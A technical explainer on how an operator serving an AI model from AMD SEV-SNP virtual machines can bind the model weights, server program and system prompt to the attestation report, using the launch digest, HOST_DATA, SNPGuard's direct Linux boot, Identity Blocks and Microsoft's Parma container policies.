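# Committing to an AI workload at launch on AMD SEV-SNP: HOST_DATA and the launch digest

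## What a SEV-SNP report fixes at launch

AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) is a feature of AMD's EPYC server processors that protects a virtual machine from the owner of the physical machine it runs on. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system; cloud companies rent them out. Normally the owner of the physical machine can read and change everything inside the virtual machine. Under SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the owner never holds. It also issues a signed 1,184-byte record of how the virtual machine started, called the attestation report, and anyone who receives the report can check the signature against AMD's certificates.

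An operator who serves an AI model from such a machine may want to show customers which model weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), server program and standing instructions are in use. The report has no entry for any of these. It describes the virtual machine's initial memory contents, a number of settings, and two short fields that AMD leaves for others to fill. If the operator wants the report to establish something about the model, they must add it as a short hash before the virtual machine executes its first instruction.

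### The parties and what the host can do

The guest is the protected virtual machine. The host is the software that the physical machine's operator runs outside the guest, mainly the hypervisor, which creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them. The AMD Secure Processor is a small separate processor on the same chip as the main CPU cores, with its own firmware. It holds the encryption keys, measures the guest at launch by computing a hash over what the host loads, and signs the reports. The verifier is whoever receives a report and decides whether to accept it, such as a customer's client program or a service that releases a decryption key only to guests that pass. The verifier compares the report with reference values, which are the values it expects to find there. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report* (Glaze, 2024) proposed a standard format for publishing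 reference values.

SEV-SNP is designed to protect a guest from a hostile host. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, list what a hostile hypervisor with full privileges can do: read and write any region of the host's memory, choose which physical memory backs the guest, inject interrupts, pause the guest, snapshot it, move it elsewhere, and control every disk and network device it uses. The hardware encrypts the guest's memory, so the host reads only ciphertext, and checks its integrity, so swapping, replaying or remapping a page triggers a fault that the guest can catch. The host can still switch the guest off, starve it of processor time, or learn something from the timing of its operations.

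The host performs the launch, so it can load a different boot image from the one the customer asked for or supply a different value for any setting it controls. The AMD Secure Processor will still start the guest unless the customer has arranged a check in advance. SEV-SNP lets a verifier detect such a substitution if the verifier has the right reference values and checks the right fields.

The verifier must still trust three things. The first is AMD, including its chips, its firmware, and its protection of the root keys. The second is the company that houses the machine, which must not attack it physically, even though in most clouds the same company runs the hypervisor that SEV-SNP treats as hostile. Asad and colleagues put invasive physical attacks outside the threat model, though they note that researchers have shown such attacks to be practical with TEE.Fail and Battering RAM. The third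 is the guest's own code, because a server program with a bug that leaks customers' prompts produces as valid a report as one without the bug.

### Hashes, dm-verity and the manifest

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, 32 bytes for SHA-256 and 48 bytes for SHA-384. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Someone who has a file's hash can therefore recognise the file later and detect a change to even a single bit.

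A plain hash is awkward for large files on a disk that the host controls. The guest has to read the whole file before it can check the hash, and if it later rereads the data from disk, the host may return something different. Linux addresses this with dm-verity, which divides a read-only disk into blocks, usually of 4 KB, and hashes each one. It then packs the hashes into blocks, hashes those, and repeats until one block remains, whose hash is the dm-verity root hash. With 32-byte hashes, 128 fit into each 4 KB block, so a 100 GiB disk, with about 26 million data blocks, needs four layers of hash blocks (204,800, then 1,600, then 13, then 1). When the guest reads a data block, the kernel hashes it and checks the hashes up to the root, which takes at most five hash computations for this disk, and returns an error if any of them fails to match. The guest needs only the 32-byte root hash from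 a trustworthy source, and the data and other hashes can be stored on the host's disk.

A manifest is a document that lists the hashes of everything in a workload. For a small language-model service it could have three lines (the values here are invented):

```
weights        dm-verity root   9b1f04…c7e4
server         sha256           52acd1…8807
system-prompt  sha256           d80e6a…193b
```

The system prompt is the operator's standing instruction to the model, which the server places before each user's text. If the operator changes one comma in it, the last line of the manifest changes, and so does the manifest's SHA-256 hash. That 32-byte hash covers all three files. To use it, a verifier needs a byte-for-byte copy of the manifest, because even a stray space at the end of a line changes the hash.

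### The three launch commands

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines the commands that the host sends to the AMD Secure Processor to start a guest. Before launch, the host sets aside a page of memory for the guest context, the processor's record of that guest. The processor encrypts this page and blocks the host from writing to it. The guest-specific fields of a later report come from this page.

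SNP_LAUNCH_START begins the launch. The host passes an 8-byte policy, a set of switches that the customer has chosen. The AMD Secure Processor checks that the machine satisfies the policy, stores it, and copies it into the POLICY field of every report. The policy stays the same for the guest's lifetime. Every verifier should check bit 19. If it is 1, the policy permits debugging and the host can use two further commands to decrypt the guest's memory and write into it, so the hashes in the report provide little assurance. SNP_LAUNCH_START also sets the running launch digest to zero and generates a random 32-byte identifier for the guest, which appears as REPORT_ID.

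The host fills the guest's memory by calling SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE repeatedly, each time specifying pages to insert. The AMD Secure Processor encrypts the pages in place and extends the launch digest page by page. It also writes four secret keys into one of the inserted pages. The guest can later use these keys to send the processor messages that the host can neither read nor alter undetected.

In principle, the host could load the model weights this way too, and the launch digest would then cover them directly. But a model of 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 140 GB, or about 34 million 4 KB pages, and every page would have to pass through what Asad and colleagues describe as an ARM Cortex-A5 microcontroller. A small boot image that carries a hash of the weights, or can find one, is more workable.

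The host ends the launch with the SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH command. The AMD Secure Processor finalises the launch digest, which then appears in the MEASUREMENT field of every report for that guest. In the same command, the host supplies HOST_DATA, 32 bytes that AMD calls "opaque host-supplied data to describe the guest". The firmware stores these bytes in the guest context without interpreting them and includes them in every report for that guest.

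The host may also pass along an identity block, a small structure that the customer has signed in advance. It holds the launch digest and policy the customer expects, and if either differs from the actual value, the command fails and the guest never runs. The identity block has no entry for HOST_DATA, so the customer cannot use it to make the firmware reject a wrong HOST_DATA value. That field must be checked by the verifier or by code inside the guest, which can read its own HOST_DATA by requesting a report.

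HOST_DATA also affects the secret keys that the AMD Secure Processor derives at a guest's request. The processor always mixes HOST_DATA into these keys, but it mixes in the launch digest only if the guest requests it. If a guest encrypts stored data with such a key, a later guest with a different HOST_DATA cannot derive the same key and so cannot decrypt the data.

Once SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH succeeds, the AMD Secure Processor marks the guest as running, and the host can execute it. At that point, the three fields that matter for committing to a workload are in the following states.

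| Field in the report | Size | Who supplies it | When it takes its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT (the launch digest) | 48 bytes | The AMD Secure Processor computes it from the pages that the host loads | Builds up during SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE, final at SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH |
| HOST_DATA | 32 bytes | The host | At SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH |
| REPORT_DATA | 64 bytes | The guest | Afresh with each request for a report |

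The guest could put the hash of its manifest into REPORT_DATA, and nothing would stop it. The trouble is that the value then comes from whatever software controls the guest at the moment of the request. If an intruder has replaced the weights, the same intruder can go on sending the old hash. The signature on the report proves that the 64 bytes came from the guest whose launch the report describes, and no more than that. REPORT_DATA is useful for other things: a random number from the verifier, which shows that the report is fresh, or the hash of the guest's public key, which lets a customer confirm that an encrypted connection ends inside this particular guest. (Since October 2024 AMD's specification also lets the host request a report about a guest. In that case the firmware fills REPORT_DATA with zeroes.)

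### Nothing to extend after launch

SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE works only while the guest is in its launch state. After SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH the firmware rejects it, so the host has no way to add a page to the digest of a running guest. The guest, for its part, can reach the AMD Secure Processor only through the encrypted messages, and AMD's specification lists all of them, nine kinds of request with nine replies. With them a guest can:

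- check processor feature values that the host has supplied
- derive a key
- obtain a report
- export a guest, import one, or absorb one with or without a helper (four separate requests, all for migration)
- install a root key for another guest that is still launching
- read timer settings.

None of these takes a hash from the guest and adds it to a measurement.

Some migration requests, however, replace a guest's whole context, including its launch digest. Migration moves a guest to another physical machine, usually with the help of a migration agent, a second SEV-SNP guest that the host ties to the first one at launch. A digest that arrives this way is only as reliable as the software that sent it. The firmware checks the measurement of the small image that assists some migrations, but AMD's list of checks includes none that compares the incoming launch digest with the memory it should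 describe. AMD counts the agent as part of what the verifier has to trust and advises verifiers to check the agent's report as well. To rule out agents, a verifier can require that bit 18 of the policy, which permits them, is 0. That bit does not prevent a guest from absorbing a context without an agent, although firmware need not support that request. In that case, HOST_DATA at least keeps the value that the new machine's host gave it.

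This account is based on revision 1.57 of the specification, from January 2025. Revision 1.58 was available by the end of June that year, when Sampat (2025) cited it in the Linux kernel patch *Add the SNP_VERIFY_MITIGATION command*. That command lets the host query and start fixes for known vulnerabilities in the firmware. NewReleases' *github google/go-sev-guest v0.14.0*, a copy of the release note for Google's library for reading reports, says revision 1.58 also adds two report fields for these fixes, LAUNCH_MIT_VECTOR and CURRENT_MIT_VECTOR. Neither change gives the guest a place to record what it has loaded. To confirm that this holds for newer firmware, readers would need to check the message list in the revision that applies.

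TDX, Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP, gives each guest four runtime measurement registers in addition to a launch measurement. Software in a TDX guest can hash a model file after boot and extend one of these registers with the hash, so every later report contains a value that depends on that file.

If an administrator logs in to an SEV-SNP guest a week after launch and replaces the model weights, attestation reports from before and after the change show the same launch digest and the same HOST_DATA. Only software inside the guest, such as a virtual TPM (a security chip implemented in software), can detect the change, and the verifier needs a reason to trust that software too.

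The manifest's hash can enter the report in two ways. The host can load it as part of the initial memory, so that it counts towards the launch digest, or pass it as HOST_DATA, which can't change once the guest starts. If the hash is in the boot image, every edit to a system prompt changes the launch digest, and the verifier needs a new reference value for the whole image. With HOST_DATA, one boot image can serve many workloads, but the report then shows only that the host supplied those 32 bytes, and the image must contain code that reads them and acts on them. Both methods depend on the host, which is the party the verifier trusts least, and the operator has to get the manifest's hash to the host before launch. The AMD Secure Processor also doesn't measure weight files that the guest reads from disk later, so something in the guest has to check each file against the manifest as it loads.

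## The measured boot image: SNPGuard and direct Linux boot

A verifier who relies on a manifest hash in the boot image has to know which launch digest to expect. That digest depends on the files in the image, where each page goes in memory, the order in which the pages are added, and the number of virtual processors.

### How the launch digest builds up

For every 4 KB page that the host loads, the AMD Secure Processor fills in a 112-byte record called PAGE_INFO and hashes it with SHA-384. The result is the new digest, which goes into the record for the next page.

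| Field in PAGE_INFO | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| DIGEST_CUR | 48 bytes | The digest so far |
| CONTENTS | 48 bytes | SHA-384 of the page, or zeroes for some page types |
| LENGTH | 2 bytes | The length of the record |
| PAGE_TYPE | 1 byte | What kind of page it is |
| IMI_PAGE | 1 byte | Whether the page belongs to the small image that assists some migrations |
| VMPL permissions | 4 bytes | What the guest's lower privilege levels may do with the page |
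| GPA | 8 bytes | The page's address in the guest's memory |

VMPLs are four privilege levels that a guest can use to separate its own software, numbered from 0 (the most privileged) to 3.

```
D0 = 48 zero bytes
D1 = SHA-384( D0 | SHA-384(page 1) | ... | address 1 )
D2 = SHA-384( D1 | SHA-384(page 2) | ... | address 2 )
```

The digest changes if the host loads the same pages in a different order or at different addresses, even if their contents are identical. This is necessary because a processor runs whatever it finds at an address, so correct code in the wrong place can do the wrong thing. The host may insert 2 MB pages instead of 4 KB pages without changing the digest, because the firmware hashes each 2 MB page as 512 consecutive 4 KB pages.

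The launch digest depends on the number of virtual processors. Each has its own page in the chain, the VMSA, which holds its starting register values, including the address of the first instruction it will execute. The same boot image therefore has a different digest on a guest with four virtual processors than on one with eight.

The launch digest also depends on the processor model, according to the documentation for VirTEE's *sev-snp-measure*, an open-source tool that predicts launch digests. QEMU, the program that many Linux hosts use to run virtual machines, writes a signature of the processor model into one of the starting registers, so a guest that starts as a different model gets a different digest. The VMSA also holds a set of feature flags. Their value was 0x1 before version 6.6 of the host's Linux kernel and is usually 0x21 from 6.6 on, because the kernel enables one more feature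 by default. Upgrading the host can therefore change the digest even if the guest is unchanged.

For four of the six page types, the firmware puts zeroes in the CONTENTS field.

| Page type | Contents hashed? | What the host can vary without changing the digest |
|---|---|---|
| NORMAL | Yes | Nothing |
| VMSA | Yes | Two clock settings, which the firmware hashes as zero |
| ZERO | No | Nothing, because the firmware writes the zeroes itself |
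| UNMEASURED | No | The entire page |
| SECRETS | No | A 16-byte value about processor workarounds; the firmware writes the secret keys |
| CPUID | No | Processor feature values, within limits that the firmware checks |

The type, address and permissions of these pages still go into the record, so a verifier who knows the expected digest also knows how many unmeasured pages there are and where they are. The guest's code must treat the contents of an UNMEASURED page as written by the host. The contents of the SECRETS page have to stay out of the hash because they include fresh random keys at every launch, and nobody could predict a digest that covered them.

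Under AMD's rule, the launch measurement does not cover the values in the CPUID page. Asad and colleagues say this in one passage but describe the page in another as part of the measurement. The firmware rejects values in the two standard ranges that would put the guest in an insecure state, but it does not check functions outside those ranges.

### Getting the kernel into the digest

As Wilke and Scopelliti (2024) explain in *SNPGuard*, the launch digest normally covers only the guest's firmware and the starting state of its virtual processors, because the host usually loads little else at launch. The firmware is OVMF, an open-source program that does for a virtual machine what the BIOS or UEFI does for a PC. It starts first, finds an operating system and hands control to it. The launch is over by then, so the host can give OVMF a different kernel on the same kind of disk without changing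 the digest.

Direct Linux boot offers a way round this. The host skips the bootloader and passes three things to the firmware itself:

- the Linux kernel
- the initial RAM disk (also called initrd or initramfs), a small set of files that the kernel unpacks into memory and from which it runs its first program
- the kernel command line, a line of text with settings.

Murik and Franke presented the scheme for an earlier generation of SEV in *Securing Linux VM boot with AMD SEV measurement*, and listed SEV-SNP among their future plans. On SEV-SNP it works as follows.

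1. Before launch, QEMU computes a hash of the kernel, one of the initial RAM disk and one of the command line.
2. QEMU writes the three hashes into an area that a special build of OVMF reserves for them. The area goes into guest memory as a measured page, so the hashes count towards the launch digest.
3. After launch, OVMF receives the three items from the host, hashes them again and compares the results with the table. If any of them differs, OVMF does not boot.

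Although the host computes the hashes in step 1, it cannot boot its own kernel undetected if the verifier has the right reference value. If the host puts its own kernel's hash in the table, the measured page changes, so the digest no longer matches the reference value. If it leaves the correct hash in place and supplies the wrong kernel, OVMF finds the mismatch inside the guest and stops. If it swaps OVMF for a copy that skips the comparison, the digest again fails to match, because it covers OVMF's own pages.

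The command line needs this protection as much as the kernel does. A host that could add `rdinit=/bin/sh` to it would make the kernel start a shell instead of the intended first program, without changing the approved kernel or RAM disk.

This works only if the operator builds OVMF from its *AmdSevX64* target, since the ordinary target lacks the support, and the host starts QEMU with the option `kernel-hashes=on`. According to Ubuntu's *Confidential Computing with AMD*, that option requires the host to supply the kernel explicitly. If the host leaves the option off, the digest will be different. In a documentation patch for QEMU, Murik also warns about firmware that stores settings between boots. The measurement does not cover that storage, so the host could change the settings unnoticed, and the operator should use a firmware build without it. His patch gives a digest formula for the older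 SEV, but the warning applies to any launch in which the storage is outside the measured pages.

### SNPGuard's two workflows

Even with the kernel, RAM disk and command line in the digest, the guest's main disk is still unprotected. Wilke and Scopelliti wrote SNPGuard to protect it using existing open-source parts. They split the boot into two stages. The first is OVMF, the kernel, the initial RAM disk and the command line, which they assume contain no secrets. The second is the root filesystem on the main disk, which holds the operating system's programs and everything the owner has installed. SNPGuard offers two ways to protect this second stage.

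In the integrity-only workflow, the owner builds a dm-verity hash tree over the root filesystem and writes the root hash into the kernel command line. The launch digest covers the command line, so it also covers the root hash and, through it, every block of the disk. A script in the initial RAM disk uses the root hash to mount the filesystem. If the host later alters a block, the guest's kernel stops with an error when it reads that block. The guest boots without interruption, and the owner can request a report at any time.

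A dm-verity disk is read-only, but Linux needs to write to some directories. SNPGuard therefore copies `/home`, `/tmp`, `/var` and similar directories into in-memory filesystems, where SEV-SNP protects them from the host. Copying slows the boot and uses memory. dm-verity no longer protects the copies, so software in the guest can change them without causing an error. An operator who wants the server program and the prompts to stay as measured should keep them in directories that remain read-only.

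In this workflow, anyone with the image can read it, so it must not contain secrets. SNPGuard deletes the SSH keys from the image and has the guest generate new ones at boot. The owner then connects over SSH and retrieves the report. The paper does not explain how the owner ties the new SSH key to the report, but putting a hash of the public key in REPORT_DATA would link them.

In the second workflow, the owner encrypts the root filesystem before handing it to the host, so the first stage must obtain the decryption key before it can continue. To do this, it uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared secret by exchanging only public values.

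1. The owner asks the guest for a report and sends a random number.
2. The guest generates a temporary key pair and requests a report with the random number and its public key in REPORT_DATA.
3. The owner checks the report, derives the shared secret, encrypts the disk key with it, and returns the encrypted key together with their own public value.
4. The guest derives the same secret, decrypts the disk key, unlocks the disk and continues to boot.

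This protects the owner's disk but does little to show a customer which model is running. The launch digest covers only the first stage, which will open any disk it receives a working key for, so two guests with different models on their encrypted disks produce the same digest. Of the two workflows, only the integrity-only one puts a hash of the workload into the report.

Wilke and Scopelliti published working code, based on AMD's patched versions of Linux and QEMU, but their paper reports no boot times, disk speeds or attempted attacks. They suggest, without testing it, that dm-verity may be faster than the encrypted disk. They wanted the first stage to start a fresh kernel from the second stage with kexec, a Linux feature that boots one kernel from another, but kexec support under SEV-SNP was still unfinished. The guest therefore keeps running the first-stage kernel, and installing a new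 kernel on the root filesystem has no effect. This is convenient for a verifier because the kernel measured in the digest is the one in use.

They also found that the workflows were not fully compatible with the public clouds. The scheme needs a particular build of the guest's firmware, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not let customers choose in 2024. It therefore suits operators who control the host's launch settings. For example, speakers at the 2025 SysTEX workshop ran SNPGuard's integrity mode on a machine with an AMD EPYC 9124 processor. They checked the attestation report before moving their data and a container recipe into the guest, where they built the container. The digest in such a set-up covers the base system but not the container, so a third party cannot use it to check the container.

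### A manifest hash on the command line

An operator who wants the digest to cover an AI workload can extend the integrity-only workflow. Take the three-line manifest from the previous section. The operator hashes the manifest file and adds the result to the command line (the parameter names and values here are invented):

```
console=ttyS0 root_hash=61c0f7…9ad2 manifest_sha256=7f3a18…e210
```

Nothing enforces the last item yet. OVMF checks only that the text is the text in the hash table, and the Linux kernel ignores parameters that it does not recognise. The job falls to the first program in the initial RAM disk. Before anything else runs, that program has to:

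1. read the command line, which Linux shows in the file `/proc/cmdline`, and find the expected hash
2. copy the manifest from disk into memory, hash the copy, and stop the guest if the hash differs
3. check the server program and the prompt against the manifest in the same way, and open the weights disk with the root hash that the manifest gives
4. start the server from the files it has checked.

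The program should then use the copy it hashed and not reread the unprotected disk. It must also be part of the measured image, and the verifier, or someone the verifier trusts, has to read its source code. If the operator forgot step 2, the guest would boot with any manifest, and its reports would look just as valid.

Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture* describes a service that works similarly. Tinfoil runs AI models in protected virtual machines. Its manifest, a configuration file, specifies the model's commitment, the container images, the version of the virtual machine image and the resources to allocate. The SHA-256 hash of this file goes into the kernel command line. Tinfoil explains elsewhere in its documentation that a program in the guest compares the file on disk with that hash at boot. The weights load after boot, so Tinfoil relies on a dm-verity root hash in the manifest to verify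 them.

A manifest lets a verifier confirm which prompt is in use with only the prompt and a file of a few hundred bytes. The operator could instead put the server and the prompt on the root filesystem, where the existing root hash would cover them, but the verifier would then need the entire disk image, perhaps several gigabytes.

If the operator changes the prompt from "You are a helpful assistant" to "You are a careful assistant", the manifest gets a new hash, which changes the command line. QEMU then writes a different command-line hash into the table, which changes the CONTENTS value of the page that holds the table. Every digest in the chain from that page on is different, including the final one. The firmware, kernel, RAM disk and weights are unchanged, but someone who has only the two digests can't tell whether the operator changed one word of the prompt or replaced the operating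 system.

The operator also has to start a new guest to apply the change, since the command line is fixed at launch. And the number of reference values grows quickly. If the operator edits the prompt once a week and offers two machine sizes on two processor models, verifiers need 208 digests a year. (Putting the manifest's hash in HOST_DATA instead would leave the digest unchanged.)

### Recomputing the digest

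A verifier does not have to take the expected digest from the operator. VirTEE's tool computes it on any ordinary computer, without AMD hardware, from the same ingredients that the host uses. For the example above, with four virtual processors, the command would be:

```
sev-snp-measure --mode snp --vcpus=4 --vcpu-type=EPYC-v4 \
  --guest-features=0x21 --ovmf=OVMF.fd \
  --kernel=vmlinuz --initrd=initrd.img \
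  --append="console=ttyS0 root_hash=61c0f7…9ad2 manifest_sha256=7f3a18…e210"
```

The tool prints 48 bytes, which the verifier compares with the MEASUREMENT field after checking the report's signature. The verifier should hash their own copy of the manifest and insert the result into the command line. Otherwise a match shows only that the guest booted with the operator's command line.

Setting the feature flags by hand is wise. In a copy of the documentation from June 2024, the tool's help text gives 0x1 as the default, but the explanation further down gives 0x21 as the new default. A verifier who relies on the wrong value gets a mismatch even when the guest is good.

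The tool adds the firmware to the digest first, then the hashes of the kernel, RAM disk and command line, then the processor states. It can stop after the firmware and save the intermediate digest. This is useful when only the prompt changes, because the firmware is by far the longest part of the chain. A 4 MiB OVMF file fills 1,024 pages, while the hash table and four processor states add five. A verifier who uses someone else's saved digest trusts that person to have started with the right firmware.

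The cloud provider Verda publishes a script that extracts the measurement from an attestation report, runs sev-snp-measure on the firmware, kernel, RAM disk and command line, and prints whether the two values match. A match shows that the guest booted with those files, but not that the files are trustworthy. If the provider supplies them as ready-made binaries, the customer still has to find out what is in them.

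### Reproducible builds and published reference values

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code gets the same file, byte for byte. Asad and colleagues name three things that prevent this: a compiler whose output varies from run to run, a dependency without a fixed version, and a timestamp inside a binary. Any of them changes a file's hash, and therefore the launch digest, without changing what the program does.

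The initial RAM disk deserves the most attention because it contains the code that enforces the manifest. SNPGuard assembles it from a Docker container image, but a container build that downloads packages can give a different result when repeated later. The paper describes no steps to prevent this. The standard Linux tool for building a dm-verity tree mixes a value called a salt into every hash. It generates the salt randomly unless the user specifies one, so by default two people who build trees over identical disks get different root hashes. An operator who wants others to reproduce the root hash has to publish the salt.

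Most customers won't rebuild the kernel themselves, so they will rely on reference values that somebody else has computed. Tinfoil uses an automated GitHub job to build each release and commit the resulting measurements to a public, append-only log. If customers check the log, the company can't quietly give one of them a different value from everyone else, though the log doesn't prove that a release is trustworthy. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* describes another channel, a "launch endorsement" for Google's firmware that the guest can receive along with AMD's certificates. This endorsement covers only the firmware, so it can't be used to verify a manifest.

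Glaze's draft would give such values a common format. It builds on CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest), a general format for reference values that the Internet Engineering Task Force is developing, and defines how to express each field of a SEV-SNP report in it. Glaze works at Google and wrote the draft as an individual proposal, though an AMD engineer reviewed it and assigned some of its identifiers. The July 2025 revision has an expiry date of 17 January 2026.

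In the draft, every report field has a numeric key. To publish the launch digest from the example, a publisher would list the key for MEASUREMENT with two values, the number 7 (for SHA-384) and the 48-byte digest. For the POLICY field, the publisher can add a mask so that a verifier compares only selected bits, such as the one that permits debugging. The format leaves harder decisions, such as whether an older image is still acceptable, to the verifier's own rules.

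The July 2025 text contains two lists of keys that disagree. MEASUREMENT has key 641 in the first and 1152 in the second. Under the draft's stated convention, a field's key is the position of its first bit in the report. MEASUREMENT starts at byte 144, which is bit 1152, so 1152 is consistent with that convention. The first list also describes HOST_DATA as a 48-byte SHA-384 digest, although the field has only 32 bytes. Software written from one list could not correctly interpret reference values written from the other.

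### The Identity Block

All of these checks happen after the guest has started. The Identity Block moves one of them forward, to the end of the launch. Besides the expected launch digest and policy, the 96-byte block holds:

- two 16-byte identifiers, for a family of images and for the particular image, which the firmware does not interpret
- a version number for the format
- a security version number for the guest, GUEST_SVN.

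The owner signs the block with an ID key. A second key, the author key, can also sign the ID key, so that an organisation can keep the author key in safe storage long term and replace the ID key when needed. The snp-create-id-block program in VirTEE's package produces the block from a measurement and the private keys.

The firmware compares the digest in the block with the one it has computed and returns the error BAD_MEASUREMENT if they differ. It then compares the policies and verifies the signatures, and marks the guest as running only if all these checks pass. It also stores the SHA-384 hashes of the public keys, which appear in every later report as ID_KEY_DIGEST and AUTHOR_KEY_DIGEST. Contrast, a product for running containers in protected virtual machines, uses the block this way. Its block carries the expected digest over the kernel, the initial RAM disk and the command line, according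 to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*.

An Identity Block can stop a malicious hypervisor from running a modified image, as Asad and colleagues propose, only if the hypervisor passes the block to the firmware. The block is optional, and if the host omits it, the firmware starts the modified image and ID_KEY_DIGEST contains zeroes. The host can also write a block for its own image and sign it with its own key, because the firmware checks the signature against whatever public key comes with the block. In both cases the guest runs, and the evidence appears only in the report. A verifier who relies on Identity Blocks therefore has to compare ID_KEY_DIGEST or AUTHOR_KEY_DIGEST with the digest of a key they already know. If an honest host loads the wrong file by mistake, the block prevents the launch without a verifier.

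A verifier who checks the key doesn't need to know the digest and can accept any guest whose block is signed with an approved key. This removes much of the burden for an operator who edits prompts every week, because the operator signs a new block for each digest and the verifiers' settings stay the same. Each block holds one digest, so the operator in the earlier example would still sign 208 blocks a year. Glaze's draft also allows this arrangement, letting verifiers treat a successful Identity Block check as a reference value, but only for the session in which they examine that report.

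Customers learn less from checking only a key than from recomputing the digest, which confirms the prompt and weights the guest committed to. From the key alone, they know only that its holder approved the launch. If the holder is the operator, they must take the operator's word for the contents. The two approaches work well together, since the digest is still in the report and customers can check it too.

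An Identity Block has no expiry date, so a host can keep launching an old image with a valid signature, including its old prompt and any security holes the operator has since fixed. The GUEST_SVN field lets a verifier reject old images. The operator raises the number when an older image should no longer be used, and the verifier rejects reports where the number is too low. The firmware copies the number into the report but doesn't enforce a minimum.

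## A policy hash in HOST_DATA: Microsoft's Parma

If the manifest's hash is in the boot image, every edit to a prompt changes the launch digest. Microsoft avoids this in Confidential Containers on Azure Container Instances, a cloud service that runs customers' programs in SEV-SNP guests. Microsoft supplies the boot image, and each customer writes an execution policy that lists what may run in the guest and how. The policy's SHA-256 hash goes into HOST_DATA. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes the design and reports its performance overhead.

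### Orders from the host

A container is a program packaged with the files it needs. The files come as a stack of layers, for example one for the basic system, one for a Python installation and one for a server program. Several containers can run on one operating-system kernel, each with its own view of the disk. Azure starts one guest for each group of containers. In the guest, a program called the guest agent creates the containers, following commands from the container shim, a program on the host.

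This gives a hostile host a route to the customer's data that memory encryption does not block. The host supplies the layers, chooses their order, sets the environment variables (named settings that a program reads when it starts), and sends the start command. It can also tell the agent to run a new command inside a container or to dump the stacks of running programs. If the agent carried out every request, the host could run a malicious container next to the customer's, inside the protected memory.

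The attestation report describes the guest's operating system and agent, but not the containers that the host starts later. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, the host starts the expected containers, waits until the guest has passed attestation and received secret data, and then loads more containers that let an attacker run code in the container group. The guest can't prevent this by putting something new in REPORT_DATA, because the host loads the extra containers after the verifier has checked the report.

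One remedy would be to move the shim into the guest, but the cloud company could then no longer manage the containers. The guest's renter could also still start anything in it, so the renter's users would have to trust the renter. Johnson and colleagues make a similar objection to TCX, another research group's design in which the containers' owner sends commands over a secure channel. The objection matters for an AI service because the operator rents the guest and the users want evidence of which model the operator is running.

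### What the execution policy contains

In Parma the host keeps the shim and goes on giving orders, but the agent consults the policy before it carries out any of 17 kinds of action. The policy has a rule for each kind, which receives the details of the request and allows or denies it. Microsoft's version uses Rego, a language for writing such rules. These are the most important actions:

| What the host asks for | Details that the rule receives |
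|---|---|
| Mount a disk that holds a layer | Its dm-verity root hash and the target path |
| Stack layers into one filesystem | An identifier, the layers in order, the target path |
| Create a container | An identifier, the command, environment variables, working directory and mounts |
| Run another program in a container or in the guest itself | The command, environment variables and working directory |
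| Mount a writable disk | The target path and whether the disk is encrypted |
| Read properties, dump stacks or log output | None |

A policy can also record what it has allowed. After allowing the agent to mount a disk at some path, for example, it can deny a later request to mount a second disk over the first.

For a small language-model service, the content of a policy might look like this (simplified, with invented values, and not in Rego):

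```
container    llm-server
layers       71c0e2…40bd, e83b5a…19f6, 9b1f04…c7e4
command      /usr/bin/serve --model /weights
environment  SYSTEM_PROMPT=You are a helpful assistant
other programs   none
log output       no
```

The third layer holds the weights, and its dm-verity root hash covers all of them. If the operator changes a word of the prompt, the policy hash in HOST_DATA changes, but the launch digest stays the same. If the boot image doesn't change, the operator in the earlier example needs 52 policy hashes and four launch digests a year instead of 208 launch digests.

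The host can read all of this because it downloads the layers unencrypted and passes the policy to the guest. A policy like the one above therefore suits published weights and a prompt that the operator doesn't mind revealing. For secret weights, Johnson and colleagues used encrypted storage in one of their experiments. A second container, called a sidecar, obtained the key after attestation and opened the storage for the model server. But they mention no hash of the model in the policy. Without one, the report would look the same if someone with the key encrypted different weights and put them in the same place. The operator could commit to specific weights by adding their hash to the sidecar's start command, provided the sidecar checks it.

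Containers also need writable scratch space. The policy can require the agent to encrypt this space and add integrity checks. The guest holds the key in protected memory and erases it once the disk is mounted.

### How the hash reaches the report

1. The customer describes the containers in an Azure Resource Manager template, the file that tells Azure what to deploy. A Microsoft command-line tool called confcom turns the template into a policy, as Microsoft explains, and outputs it in Base64, a way of writing binary data as plain text. Microsoft's name for it is a confidential computing enforcement policy, or CCE policy. The customer adds the text to the template and deploys it.
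2. The host hashes the policy and passes the hash to the AMD Secure Processor as HOST_DATA when it ends the launch.
3. The container shim sends the policy itself to the guest agent.
4. The guest agent hashes the document it has received, requests an attestation report and compares the hash with the report's HOST_DATA field. If they differ, it returns an error.
5. The agent adopts the policy and begins to answer the host's requests.

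Johnson and colleagues mention SHA-512 as a possible hash, but its 64 bytes would not fit into the 32-byte field. Microsoft's documentation specifies SHA-256.

Microsoft's engineers added the comparison in step 4 with a code change, *Add guest package for fetching attestation report via syscall* (2022). The reviewers found the formats confusing, because the host's software decodes the Base64 text to binary before passing it on, and the guest's code then converts the value it reads into a string of digits. HOST_DATA holds the hash of the decoded policy, so a verifier that hashes the Base64 text gets a different result and rejects a guest it should accept.

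### Two checks on a value from the host

The host, which the customer is guarding against, computes the hash in step 2. HOST_DATA is still useful because the guest checks the policy's hash against it, and the verifier checks that HOST_DATA matches the hash of the customer's policy. The verifier also checks that the launch digest belongs to an image that performs the guest's check. Suppose the customer's policy is P, and the host wants the guest to accept Q, which is identical except that it also allows a shell in the model server's container.

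If the host puts the hash of Q in HOST_DATA and sends Q to the guest, the guest agent accepts Q because its hash matches the field, and the guest runs under Q. But every report the guest produces then carries the hash of Q, so a verifier that expects the hash of P rejects the report.

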